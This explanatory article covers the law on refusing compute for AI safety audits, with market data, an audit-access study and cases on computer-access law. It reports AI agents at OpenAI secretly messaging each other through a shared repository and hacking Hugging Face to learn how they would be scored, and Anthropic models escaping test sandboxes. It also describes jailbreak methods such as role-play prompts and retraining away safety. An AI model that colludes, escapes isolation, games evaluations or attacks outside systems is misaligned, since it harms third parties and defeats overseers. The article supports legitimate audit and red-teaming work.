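# Can owners of computing power lawfully refuse it for AI safety audits and research?

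## What is being refused, and why do auditors and researchers need it?

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and test AI models. People usually measure it in chip-hours, and one chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. A small number of companies own most of the world's supply, and anyone who wants to examine an AI model for danger needs compute, usually from one of them. Property owners can ordinarily choose their customers, and a company with a full data centre has commercial reasons to turn people away. But some of those people may be trying to find out whether the company's own product, or its biggest customer's, is safe. Whether the owner may lawfully refuse them depends on property law, contract law, competition law, AI statutes and emergency powers.

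In a safety audit, someone independent of an AI model's developer examines the model or the developer's safety practices. Safety research is broader and includes work on finding, understanding or reducing the dangers of AI models, whether or not the developer asked for it. Both need computing power because the main way to learn what a model does is to run it many times on many inputs, and a large model needs expensive chips to run even once.

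### Who owns the machines

A different company can refuse at each step of the supply chain. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC held 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share covers chips of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to AI chips. Auditors don't buy from TSMC, but its output limits how many chips are available.

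Most outsiders would go to cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity in their data centres. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Synergy Research Group's estimates of market share for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Alibaba and Oracle 4% each. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, had 3%, and the specialist provider CoreWeave had 2%. The top three firms therefore held 61% of a market worth $168 billion that quarter, up 55% from a year earlier. These shares cover all cloud infrastructure, including a great deal of computing unrelated to AI.

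Ownership of AI chips in particular looks more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI converts chips of different makes into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip, so that it can add them up. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance varies with the job, but the unit is good enough for comparing fleets of chips.

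At the last step stand the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The estimates for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are these:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented from cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's |
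| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented from cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's, which also rents capacity to others |

The last column matters most for the law. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity. Each controls what happens on the machines from day to day, but its provider also sets rules, and a developer may have to check its rental contract before giving an outsider access. The roles also overlap, since SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google while competing with both in AI models.

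Independent developers hold less than half of all AI compute. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. In principle, a researcher refused by one company can ask others, but much of the remaining compute is already committed. Google, for example, splits its chips between DeepMind, other internal uses and cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Outside researchers can rent only the cloud customers' share.

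### Capacity, access, and the compute to use it

"They refused us compute" can describe three quite different events, and the legal answer changes with each.

A chip maker can refuse to sell chips, and a cloud provider can refuse to rent out computing capacity. This kind of refusal is the most similar to a shopkeeper declining a customer.

A developer can refuse model access, meaning permission to query a model or inspect its internals. Access comes in degrees. A tester with "black-box" access can send inputs and see only the outputs. With more access, the tester may also see the probabilities the model gave to each word, then the intermediate values it computed to reach an answer (its "hidden layers"), and finally the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

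A developer can also grant access to a model but withhold the compute needed to use it. For example, a tester might get a login but only a few thousand queries, a cap on how much text the model will process per minute, or no time on the cluster where the model runs. These limits may look like technical settings in the company's records, but a tight enough cap has much the same effect as denying access.

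Whether auditors can get access and compute separately depends on the model. If the developer has published the weights, nobody needs permission to inspect them, and an auditor needs only the machines to run them. If the model is unreleased, the weights normally stay on machines the developer controls, so an auditor with its own chips would still have no model to run. Access and compute then come from the same company, often together. For example, credits for an API, the interface through which software sends queries to a model, provide both permission to use the model and a certain amount of compute.

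So a right to rent chips would do little for someone auditing an unreleased model, and researchers studying a published model would gain little from a right of model access.

### Three cases

Three people reappear throughout the following sections. Their workloads here are illustrative, priced at an assumed rental rate of $3 per chip-hour.

The renting researcher is independent and wants to hire chips to study an openly available model, including its harmful behaviour. One such model is Llama-3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published. Its 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so it does not fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The researcher might rent a server with eight H100s for two weeks to test the model, retrain it a little to see what undoes its safety training, and test it again. That is 2,688 chip-hours (8 × 336) and costs about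 $8,000, which a modest grant would cover. The obstacle is more likely to be the cloud provider's acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses, because an experiment that draws out harmful behaviour can look to the provider just like the harmful behaviour itself.

The outside auditor must test an unreleased model on the developer's machines, some of them leased from a cloud provider. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that they used roughly $400,000 of API credits over six days. At $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 133,000 chip-hours, or some 900 chips running continuously for six days. The true number is probably lower, since an API price covers more than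 chip rental. The 900-chip figure is about fifty times what the renting researcher needs, but only roughly one in 1,900 of the chips in OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

The in-house team is a developer's own safety staff, whom management has refused a share of the company's compute. By Epoch's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers. One per cent of the research half would be about 8,700 H100-equivalents, or 6.3 million chip-hours over thirty days, worth around $19 million at the same assumed price. These staff already have the access that auditors ask for, but they lack priority in using the company's compute. That is why OpenAI's public promise in 2023 to give its safety staff 20% of the compute it had then secured drew so much attention.

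Requests for safety compute vary too much in size to be treated alike. An owner who can easily spare 3,000 chip-hours might have to delay a product to spare six million.

### What more compute buys an auditor

Auditors ask for more access, data and compute. Developers resist giving access most, because it exposes trade secrets. If more compute could make up for less access, auditors could accept less access in exchange for more compute. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) set out to measure how far compute can substitute for access.

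Goyal and colleagues simulate an auditor with limited resources. The auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that takes as input whatever the audit allows it to access in the target model and outputs a verdict. They choose a task with a known right answer, fix the level of model access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, train the probe under those limits, and score it on cases not used in training. They repeat this for every combination of limits in a grid. Connecting the points with equal scores gives a curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve runs from "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor can substitute one for the other. If it runs parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis does not improve the score.

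They did this for three tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

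The probe's access increased in steps. For the classifiers, it received first only the prediction, then the raw score behind it, then three hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. For the language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B), it received the text of the reply, then a summary of the word probabilities, then the model's internal state at six depths. Goyal and colleagues trained 64 probes for every combination to separate real effects from chance, which came to nearly 72,000 probes for lie detection alone.

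The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on how many queries it had. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was not too small. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is measured from outputs, so an auditor who can see enough of them has little reason to examine the classifier's internals.

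In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with a plausible-looking response that the model gave to some other input. The probe is measured by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.5, whatever its size and however many queries it had. Adding access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping after about 100 per model. Since more compute did not help an auditor who could see only the predictions, the result suggests that free computing credits are a poor substitute for access.

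Lie detection fell in between. The probe used a question and a reply to predict whether the model had lied, and was scored the same way. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 for a probe without access to hidden layers, but only 0.06 for a probe with access. More transcripts therefore partly made up for missing layers, but a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer still scored only 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral was an exception, because more data could make up for the missing layers.

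When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it normally gives, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made the transfer worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lies, probably because the probe learned the quirks of its training examples. A larger probe still helped slightly, by 0.03. An auditor looking for a form of deception that nobody has catalogued faces the same problem, so the 0.98 or 0.99 that a probe can score on familiar lies should offer little reassurance.

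There are two other reasons for caution. The classifiers in the first two tasks are toy models with five inputs. The contour plots also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look better than it would in a real audit, where the auditor gets one run and does not know whether it was the best one.

The larger problem with using the study to argue about refusing computing power is its definition of "compute". Goyal and colleagues use the word for the number of parameters in the auditor's own detector, which never exceeds 200,000. Llama 70B has 350,000 times as many. The study therefore does not measure how much computing power it takes to evaluate a frontier model, and "more compute helps little" does not mean that an auditor can do without chips. Most of the chip-hours in a real audit go into running the target model, which the study counts under data, as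 the number of queries. Its results on data are therefore the ones that bear on a refusal of computing power. They suggest that extra runs help a lot when an auditor can see only outputs, provided the outputs contain the evidence at all, and much less when the auditor can see inside the model.

### Six days at OpenAI

The $400,000 investigation shows the obstacles an outside inquiry faces at a frontier developer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions on a computer, and each was supposed to be isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. Roughly 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company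 that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test would score them.

OpenAI brought in outsiders by agreement, not under any audit statute. Wijk and colleagues were three people: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI invited them back twice, which made six. They had seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked was out of scope, and so were the planned remedies and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to 13. The investigators say OpenAI set it from June 26, though nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later.)

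The investigators could not query the main model in the attack, an internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could request more data and received it several times. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the engagement. It also limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than a hundred. The investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but say they worried that a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected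 some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. That is an uncomfortable admission in an audit, but this kind of pressure is hard to avoid when the audited company decides whether to allow another one.

OpenAI did, however, give the investigators more compute when they asked for it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three people could not read that in six days, so they had AI agents read it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. OpenAI first capped them at 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the cap at their request to 180 million and finally to 400 million. If the average transcript ran to five million tokens, one pass through the whole set would take about two hours and forty minutes at the first limit and sixteen minutes at the last. That is a large difference for people who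 need to ask a question of the data, look at the answer and ask a better one. OpenAI could easily have refused the extra compute by leaving the cap where it was, and that refusal would have been hard to notice.

A refusal can also happen without anyone deciding to refuse. The model's automatic filters for cybersecurity content hindered the investigators at first because they were reading material from a cyberattack. OpenAI gave them a version without the filters, which they call crucial to the work.

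Although generous, this arrangement left Wijk and colleagues relying on the audited company's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the evidence. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on that model. They caught it making errors and siding too readily with the attacking agents, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose. They could have checked its work by running another developer's model on rented machines, but that compute would have been of little use unless OpenAI also let them take the transcripts outside the company.

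The closest thing to a refusal of compute in the investigators' account of the set-up was minor. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them given limits on time and compute. It retrieved exact times for twenty actions, and the investigators estimated the rest.

Neither Wijk and colleagues nor Goyal and colleagues describe an owner who was willing to open a model to an auditor but would not supply the computing power. Clear public examples are probably rare, partly because access to models has been scarcer than compute, and partly because refusals of compute leave little trace. Cloud providers do not publish lists of the customers they decline, and when a safety team loses an internal budget dispute over chips, outsiders hear about it only if someone on the team tells them.

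## Can an owner keep safety researchers off its machines?

Usually it can, because a private company in the United States doesn't need a reason to turn a customer away. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court called this freedom long recognised. Prosecutors had charged Colgate, the soap maker, with breaking antitrust law by cutting off dealers who sold below its chosen prices. The Court sided with Colgate, saying that a trader who wasn't trying to create or keep a monopoly could use "his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". A cloud provider has the same default freedom to refuse safety research that it finds alarming or not worth the trouble.

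Antitrust law, contracts and specific statutes can all narrow an owner's freedom to refuse researchers. Discrimination law applies to nearly every business and protects people for who they are. The US Civil Rights Act of 1866 gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race, so a provider can't refuse a Black researcher a server that it would rent to a white one. The researcher would have to prove that the provider would have rented the server if not for the researcher's race, as the Supreme Court held in 2020 in a case about Comcast's refusal to carry a Black-owned company's television channels. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act has a longer list of characteristics, including sex, religion, disability and citizenship, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics.

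"Safety researcher" is on none of these lists, and a job or research topic has little in common with the characteristics that are. In *White v. Square* (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer sued the payments company Square under the Unruh Act because its terms of service barred bankruptcy lawyers. California's Supreme Court held that he could sue without first signing up, but it did not decide whether the Act protects occupations. A researcher could try the same argument, but the provider would reply that it objects to what the researcher does on its machines and would object to anyone else doing it.

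The in-house team has even less to work with, since its employer controls the machines and decides which staff may use them.

### What the owner can sue for

Suppose a researcher pays for an account to use a developer's online model and sends 20,000 prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards. The developer closes the account and emails the researcher, withdrawing permission to use the service. The researcher opens a second account with a different card and phone number, pays as before, and finishes the experiment. Academics described this workaround to the US government in a copyright proceeding, according to the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

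The developer can close the second account too without going to court. It needs a court only to get damages or an order to stay away, and its possible claims vary a lot in strength.

The oldest is trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. US courts have disagreed about how much harm the owner must show. Trespass to land, by contrast, requires no proof of harm, so a developer can eject an auditor from its building without showing that the auditor damaged anything.

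In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal trial judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop running software that visited eBay's site about 100,000 times a day to copy auction listings. By eBay's count, these visits made up at most 1.53% of the requests it received, and they did not damage its systems. The judge reasoned that Bidder's Edge had still deprived eBay of the use of that part of its capacity, and that others would do the same if the court allowed it.

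But the owner lost in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 staff, and switched sending computers to get around Intel's blocks. Intel's complaint was about what the messages said and how long staff spent reading them. California's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this did not count as harm to the computers, which had worked normally throughout. An owner had to show that the system was damaged or impaired.

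*Hamidi* is the authority in California, where many AI developers are based, so trespass is a weak claim against the researcher with two accounts. If each prompt and reply came to 2,000 tokens, the experiment would use 40 million tokens, all paid for by the researcher. OpenAI at first allowed its invited investigators 40 million tokens every minute. The claim gets stronger as the job gets bigger, because an owner whose chips are all busy can point to the customers it had to turn away. A renting researcher who somehow kept an eight-chip server after the provider ended the rental would keep everyone else off it, which is close to ordinary trespass.

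### When does a second account become hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, is more frightening for a researcher because it carries prison terms as well as damages. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a company suing under the part of the Act most relevant here must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or by exceeding it, and so obtained information from a "protected computer". That term covers practically any machine on the internet. The company must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

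Most of this is easy to show for the second account. The researcher logged in deliberately and obtained information, in this case the model's replies. A large company could also reach $5,000 in losses fairly easily, since the trial judge in the Amazon case counted the hours staff spent building tools to detect and block the visitor. Some courts, though, take a narrower view of loss and look for technological harm, such as damaged files. The dispute would therefore mostly be about authorisation.

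The Supreme Court narrowed that term in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, whatever his reason. This helps a researcher whose account is still open, because using permitted access for a purpose the company dislikes is not by itself hacking. But the Court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a system off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can.

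In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, thought hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA by copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. The decision is of limited help to safety researchers because commercial models usually require a login.

The worst precedent for the researcher is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power had promotional messages sent through Facebook with the permission of Facebook's users. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing. A court could treat the developer's email like that letter. The researcher would answer that the developer sells accounts to anyone with a card and had allowed the second account. Courts also have to read ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and Smith notes that the same reading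 applies in civil cases. The owner's chances probably depend on how clear and personal the ban was. A lawyer's letter to a named person is much better evidence than an automatic suspension notice.

Having an AI agent send the prompts would not help. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop for its user. In March 2026 the trial judge barred Perplexity from creating or using Amazon accounts for its agents and ordered it to destroy the data those agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit vacated that order in August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user had accessed Amazon's computers and the assistant was only a tool. The ruling helps the toolmaker but puts responsibility on whoever directs the tool, as *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research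 from the group disclose.io, points out. The court also left Amazon free to pursue contract and tort claims.

A banned researcher may be able to study a model with less legal risk by collecting transcripts that other customers choose to donate. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, and the same logic could cover donated transcripts. However, the researcher would no longer pick the prompts, and asking donors to run a prepared list would look more like *Power Ventures*.

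The CFAA also punishes people who use unauthorised access to obtain something of value by fraud. If they obtain only the use of the computer, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. The renting researcher's job, at about $8,000, would exceed that threshold if the researcher ran it on credits obtained by deception. It is less clear that someone who gives a false name but pays the full price commits fraud.

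California's own computer-access law also covers using computer services without permission and sets no $5,000 minimum for a lawsuit. Both the owner and the lessee of a computer can sue under it, so when a developer leases its machines, the cloud provider may also have a claim against an outside auditor. The developer's invitation may not protect the auditor if the provider has told the auditor to stay out.

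### Is a jailbreak prompt like picking a lock?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act. If each of the 20,000 prompts counted as one act, the researcher would owe between $4 million and $50 million.

Jonathan Weiss, with support from security companies and academics, petitioned for an exemption for AI research in the rulemaking that ended in 2024. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in to stress the value of AI safety research. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the petition because the Register thought the researchers' methods were mostly not circumvention in the first place. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it.

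The US Copyright Office considered three barriers: logins, rate limits and the model's safeguards. A login controls access, so breaking through it could violate Section 1201. But most trial courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use them, and the Register applied this to new accounts opened after a ban. Rate limits don't qualify as access controls because they only require users to wait. Bypassing a model's safeguards with "jailbreak" prompts, such as a question about malware wrapped in a role-play, is also unlikely to count as circumvention, because the system processes these prompts like any others and an almost unlimited variety of them gets through. Retraining a model until its safety training wears off is unlikely to count either, partly because users sometimes do that by accident.

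The Copyright Office said it was not approving any of this conduct, and its reading does not bind a court. Even so, a developer suing over the second account would have a weak claim under Section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had backed the petition, was pleased with the clarification, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

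The Register concluded that the real obstacles were the platforms' terms of service and their control over their own systems. In the example, the owner's strongest claim is breach of contract. Whoever opened the second account agreed to terms that very likely forbid returning after a ban, and the developer can sue over a breach without proving hacking. LinkedIn lost to hiQ on the CFAA in the appeals court but later won a ruling that hiQ had broken its user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

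A developer that wins a contract claim may still collect little money. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over data gathered for critical reports, seeking tens of millions of dollars for the loss of advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published. X appealed. A developer could probably recover the cost of dealing with the second account, but would have more trouble recovering damages from the researcher for embarrassment caused by the findings.

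The same researcher would face a greater risk of prosecution in Britain. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make a computer perform any function in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Prosecutors need not show damage, a minimum loss or a bad motive, and researchers have no public-interest defence. The email closing the first account would be good evidence that the researcher knew the access was unauthorised. The defence would have to argue that the developer consented when it accepted the second registration, and that argument is hard to make if the researcher hid who they were.

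### Promises not to punish

These claims can deter researchers even if few succeed. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' rules against misuse also discouraged honest safety testing. Terms of service often prohibited the research, and companies could enforce them by suspending accounts. Groups supporting the copyright petition made the same complaint and added that researchers feared suspension without any chance to appeal. A suspension can also disrupt a researcher's other work if it depends on the same account.

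They proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to take legal action against good-faith, public-interest researchers who follow established practice for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account termination. Researchers would need both, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost their account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a shorter version of the argument, says both should cover every kind of undesirable output that a company's terms prohibit. Researchers would be protected only if they obeyed the law and strict disclosure rules, and someone would judge afterwards whether they had. This answers the worry that criminals would call themselves researchers, but honest researchers could not be sure they were protected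 until the work was done.

Even a company that adopted both commitments would not have to supply any compute. The academics in the copyright proceeding also complained that platforms restrict purchases of extra usage, withdraw models in the middle of a study and cut off previously available outputs. A safe harbour would not prevent these practices, because none of them is a punishment. It also would not require a cloud provider to supply a server to the renting researcher. In the example, the technical safe harbour would have kept the researcher's first account open, so a second would have been unnecessary. However, that protection helps only researchers the company has already accepted as customers.

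Governments have given researchers some protection from prosecution, mostly for work on security. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a written policy against charging good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also does not clearly cover a researcher testing whether a model will discriminate by race, which is a safety problem but not obviously a security flaw. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum allowing vetted private firms to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum created no safe harbour for researchers, as another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) observed, so their protection still depends on prosecutors' discretion.

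The US Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Register intends to renew every existing copyright exemption except one concerning medical device repair, so the exemption for good-faith security research should continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped the remaining petitions into ten classes, and supporters have until December 7, 2026 to file their evidence. By the Register's 2024 reasoning, a new exemption for AI research would change little for people using an ordinary login, because they aren't circumventing anything.

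British reform has been slow. Campaigners began calling for changes to the Computer Misuse Act in January 2020, according to Computer Weekly's timeline. In May 2026 the government promised to include reform in a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, but said the test was whether researchers would get a clear and workable defence. Until then, researchers have to rely on goodwill. One told The Record that a senior police officer's advice was not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A separate amendment in the House of Lords would require ministers to report within a year on whether good-faith researchers need a defence. The committee had not reached it by September 3, according to a third issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

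Latvia's defence ministry has proposed a stronger measure, a statutory right to probe the systems of essential and important service providers for vulnerabilities. An official note accompanying the July 2026 draft states that it would bar organisations from using restrictive terms to narrow researchers' disclosure rights, which no American measure described here would do. But researchers' protection depends on whether the system was harmed, which *Policy Pulse* identifies as a serious flaw because a careful researcher could lose protection if a fragile server crashed. The draft is also about finding security holes, and would not entitle anyone to run a large experiment at the provider's expense.

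The larger AI companies have been building access programmes for people they choose. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber only to members of a strictly vetted tier. The model completes 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard version. Google opened a cybersecurity model to "trusted defenders" in September. This is better than a safe harbour for those admitted, because they get a more useful model as well as permission to use it. But neither company had published its eligibility criteria by early September, *Policy Pulse* reported. A researcher they reject also has no obvious way to appeal.

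Invited testers can also lose access. After some of its models escaped their test environments in July 2026 and broke into three organisations' systems, Anthropic paused both its own and outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. It had an obvious safety reason. A safe harbour would have protected the outside testers from punishment, but it would not have required Anthropic to keep giving them a model to test.

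## What do contracts and public promises allow or oblige an owner to do?

Cloud providers' standard contracts give researchers very little guarantee of computing power. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud can each end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and a provider that suspects a breach can cut the customer off much sooner.

### The terms at four cloud providers

Small customers accept a provider's terms with a click. AWS (2026) covers suspension and termination in its customer agreement, and AWS (2021) lists only six bans in its acceptable use policy. Microsoft covers its Azure cloud in general terms for online services, which supplement a Microsoft customer agreement. Google Cloud (2025) has terms of service and a separate acceptable use policy. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, has a public *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) and *Terms of Service*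 (2022).

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining or dropping a customer | Can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice | Customer has no rights until Microsoft accepts the order | Can end cloud services for any reason with 30 days' notice | Customer gets only a revocable licence |
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible liability or fraud, material breach, non-payment | Breach of the acceptable use policy | Breach of the policy, late payment, legal compliance, protecting the service | Breach of the policy, as CoreWeave judges in good faith, even if unintentional |
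| Notice before suspension | None; suspension starts with the notice | "Reasonable" notice, unless Microsoft thinks it must act at once | 24 hours to correct a policy violation, with broad exceptions | None |
| Malware and security testing | No violating the security of any system | No distributing malware; no unauthorised access | No distributing viruses; no testing Google's services for vulnerabilities | No security or malware research without written consent |
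| Weapons content | No specific ban; no promoting violence or serious harm | No specific ban; a separate code covers Microsoft's own AI services | No specific ban; no promoting terrorism or illegal violence | No specific ban; no inciting violence or promoting terrorism |
| Publishing benchmarks | Allowed if others can replicate them | No ban in the acceptable use policy | Allowed on similar conditions | No ban in the acceptable use policy |
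| Research exception | None | None | None | Only with written consent |

None of the four commits to accepting new customers. A provider can also refuse a customer without saying so, because new accounts often start with a quota of zero for the largest AI servers and the customer has to ask for more.

Another clause may cancel Google's 24-hour promise. Google Cloud can suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of a list of restrictions, one of which bans using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, this makes every policy violation a ground for immediate suspension. A customer would argue that this reading makes the 24-hour promise pointless, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. Google would reply that its power to suspend immediately applies "notwithstanding" the promise. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks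 changes to online terms, Google tightened its rules again in September 2026 and can now terminate immediately, without allowing the usual 30 days to fix a material breach, if it reasonably decides that the customer can't fix it.

The benchmark clauses are less of a problem than they sound, because they concern the performance of the cloud service. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI workloads, has a typical one in its *Acceptable Use Policy*. Customers may publish tests of the service if they disclose enough for others to replicate them and let Anyscale test their products in return. A researcher who publishes results about a Llama model isn't benchmarking the service that ran the model.

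### Would the renting researcher break the rules?

Suppose the researcher renting the computing power tests Llama-3.3 70B before and after retraining it, and the tests include asking the model for malware. This appears to be allowed on AWS, since the researcher doesn't attack anyone's system or send the malware to anyone. AWS may also consider what a customer does to prevent misuse, so a written plan for containing the outputs would help.

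Google's ban on testing for vulnerabilities protects Google's own services, so it doesn't cover the researcher's tests on a separately installed copy of Llama. Microsoft bans evading "metaprompts", the standing instructions an operator gives a model, but that rule also covers only services Microsoft runs. If the researcher sent the same prompts to a model hosted by Microsoft and tried to get around its instructions, that would breach the policy, and Microsoft's automatic classifiers might detect it.

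CoreWeave's policy is harder to apply. It covers security or malware research "on or using" its services, and testing whether a model will write malware on request is arguably malware research. It is less clear whether measuring a model's tendency to lie counts as security research. Asking first is safer, but it gives CoreWeave a chance to refuse an experiment it might never have noticed.

A researcher who guesses wrong could also lose the rent. If a customer with reserved machines materially breaks the terms, CoreWeave can suspend the machines immediately, but any cancellation takes effect only at the end of the month, and the refund covers only the period after that. A customer whose two-week reservation starts and ends in the same month would get no refund.

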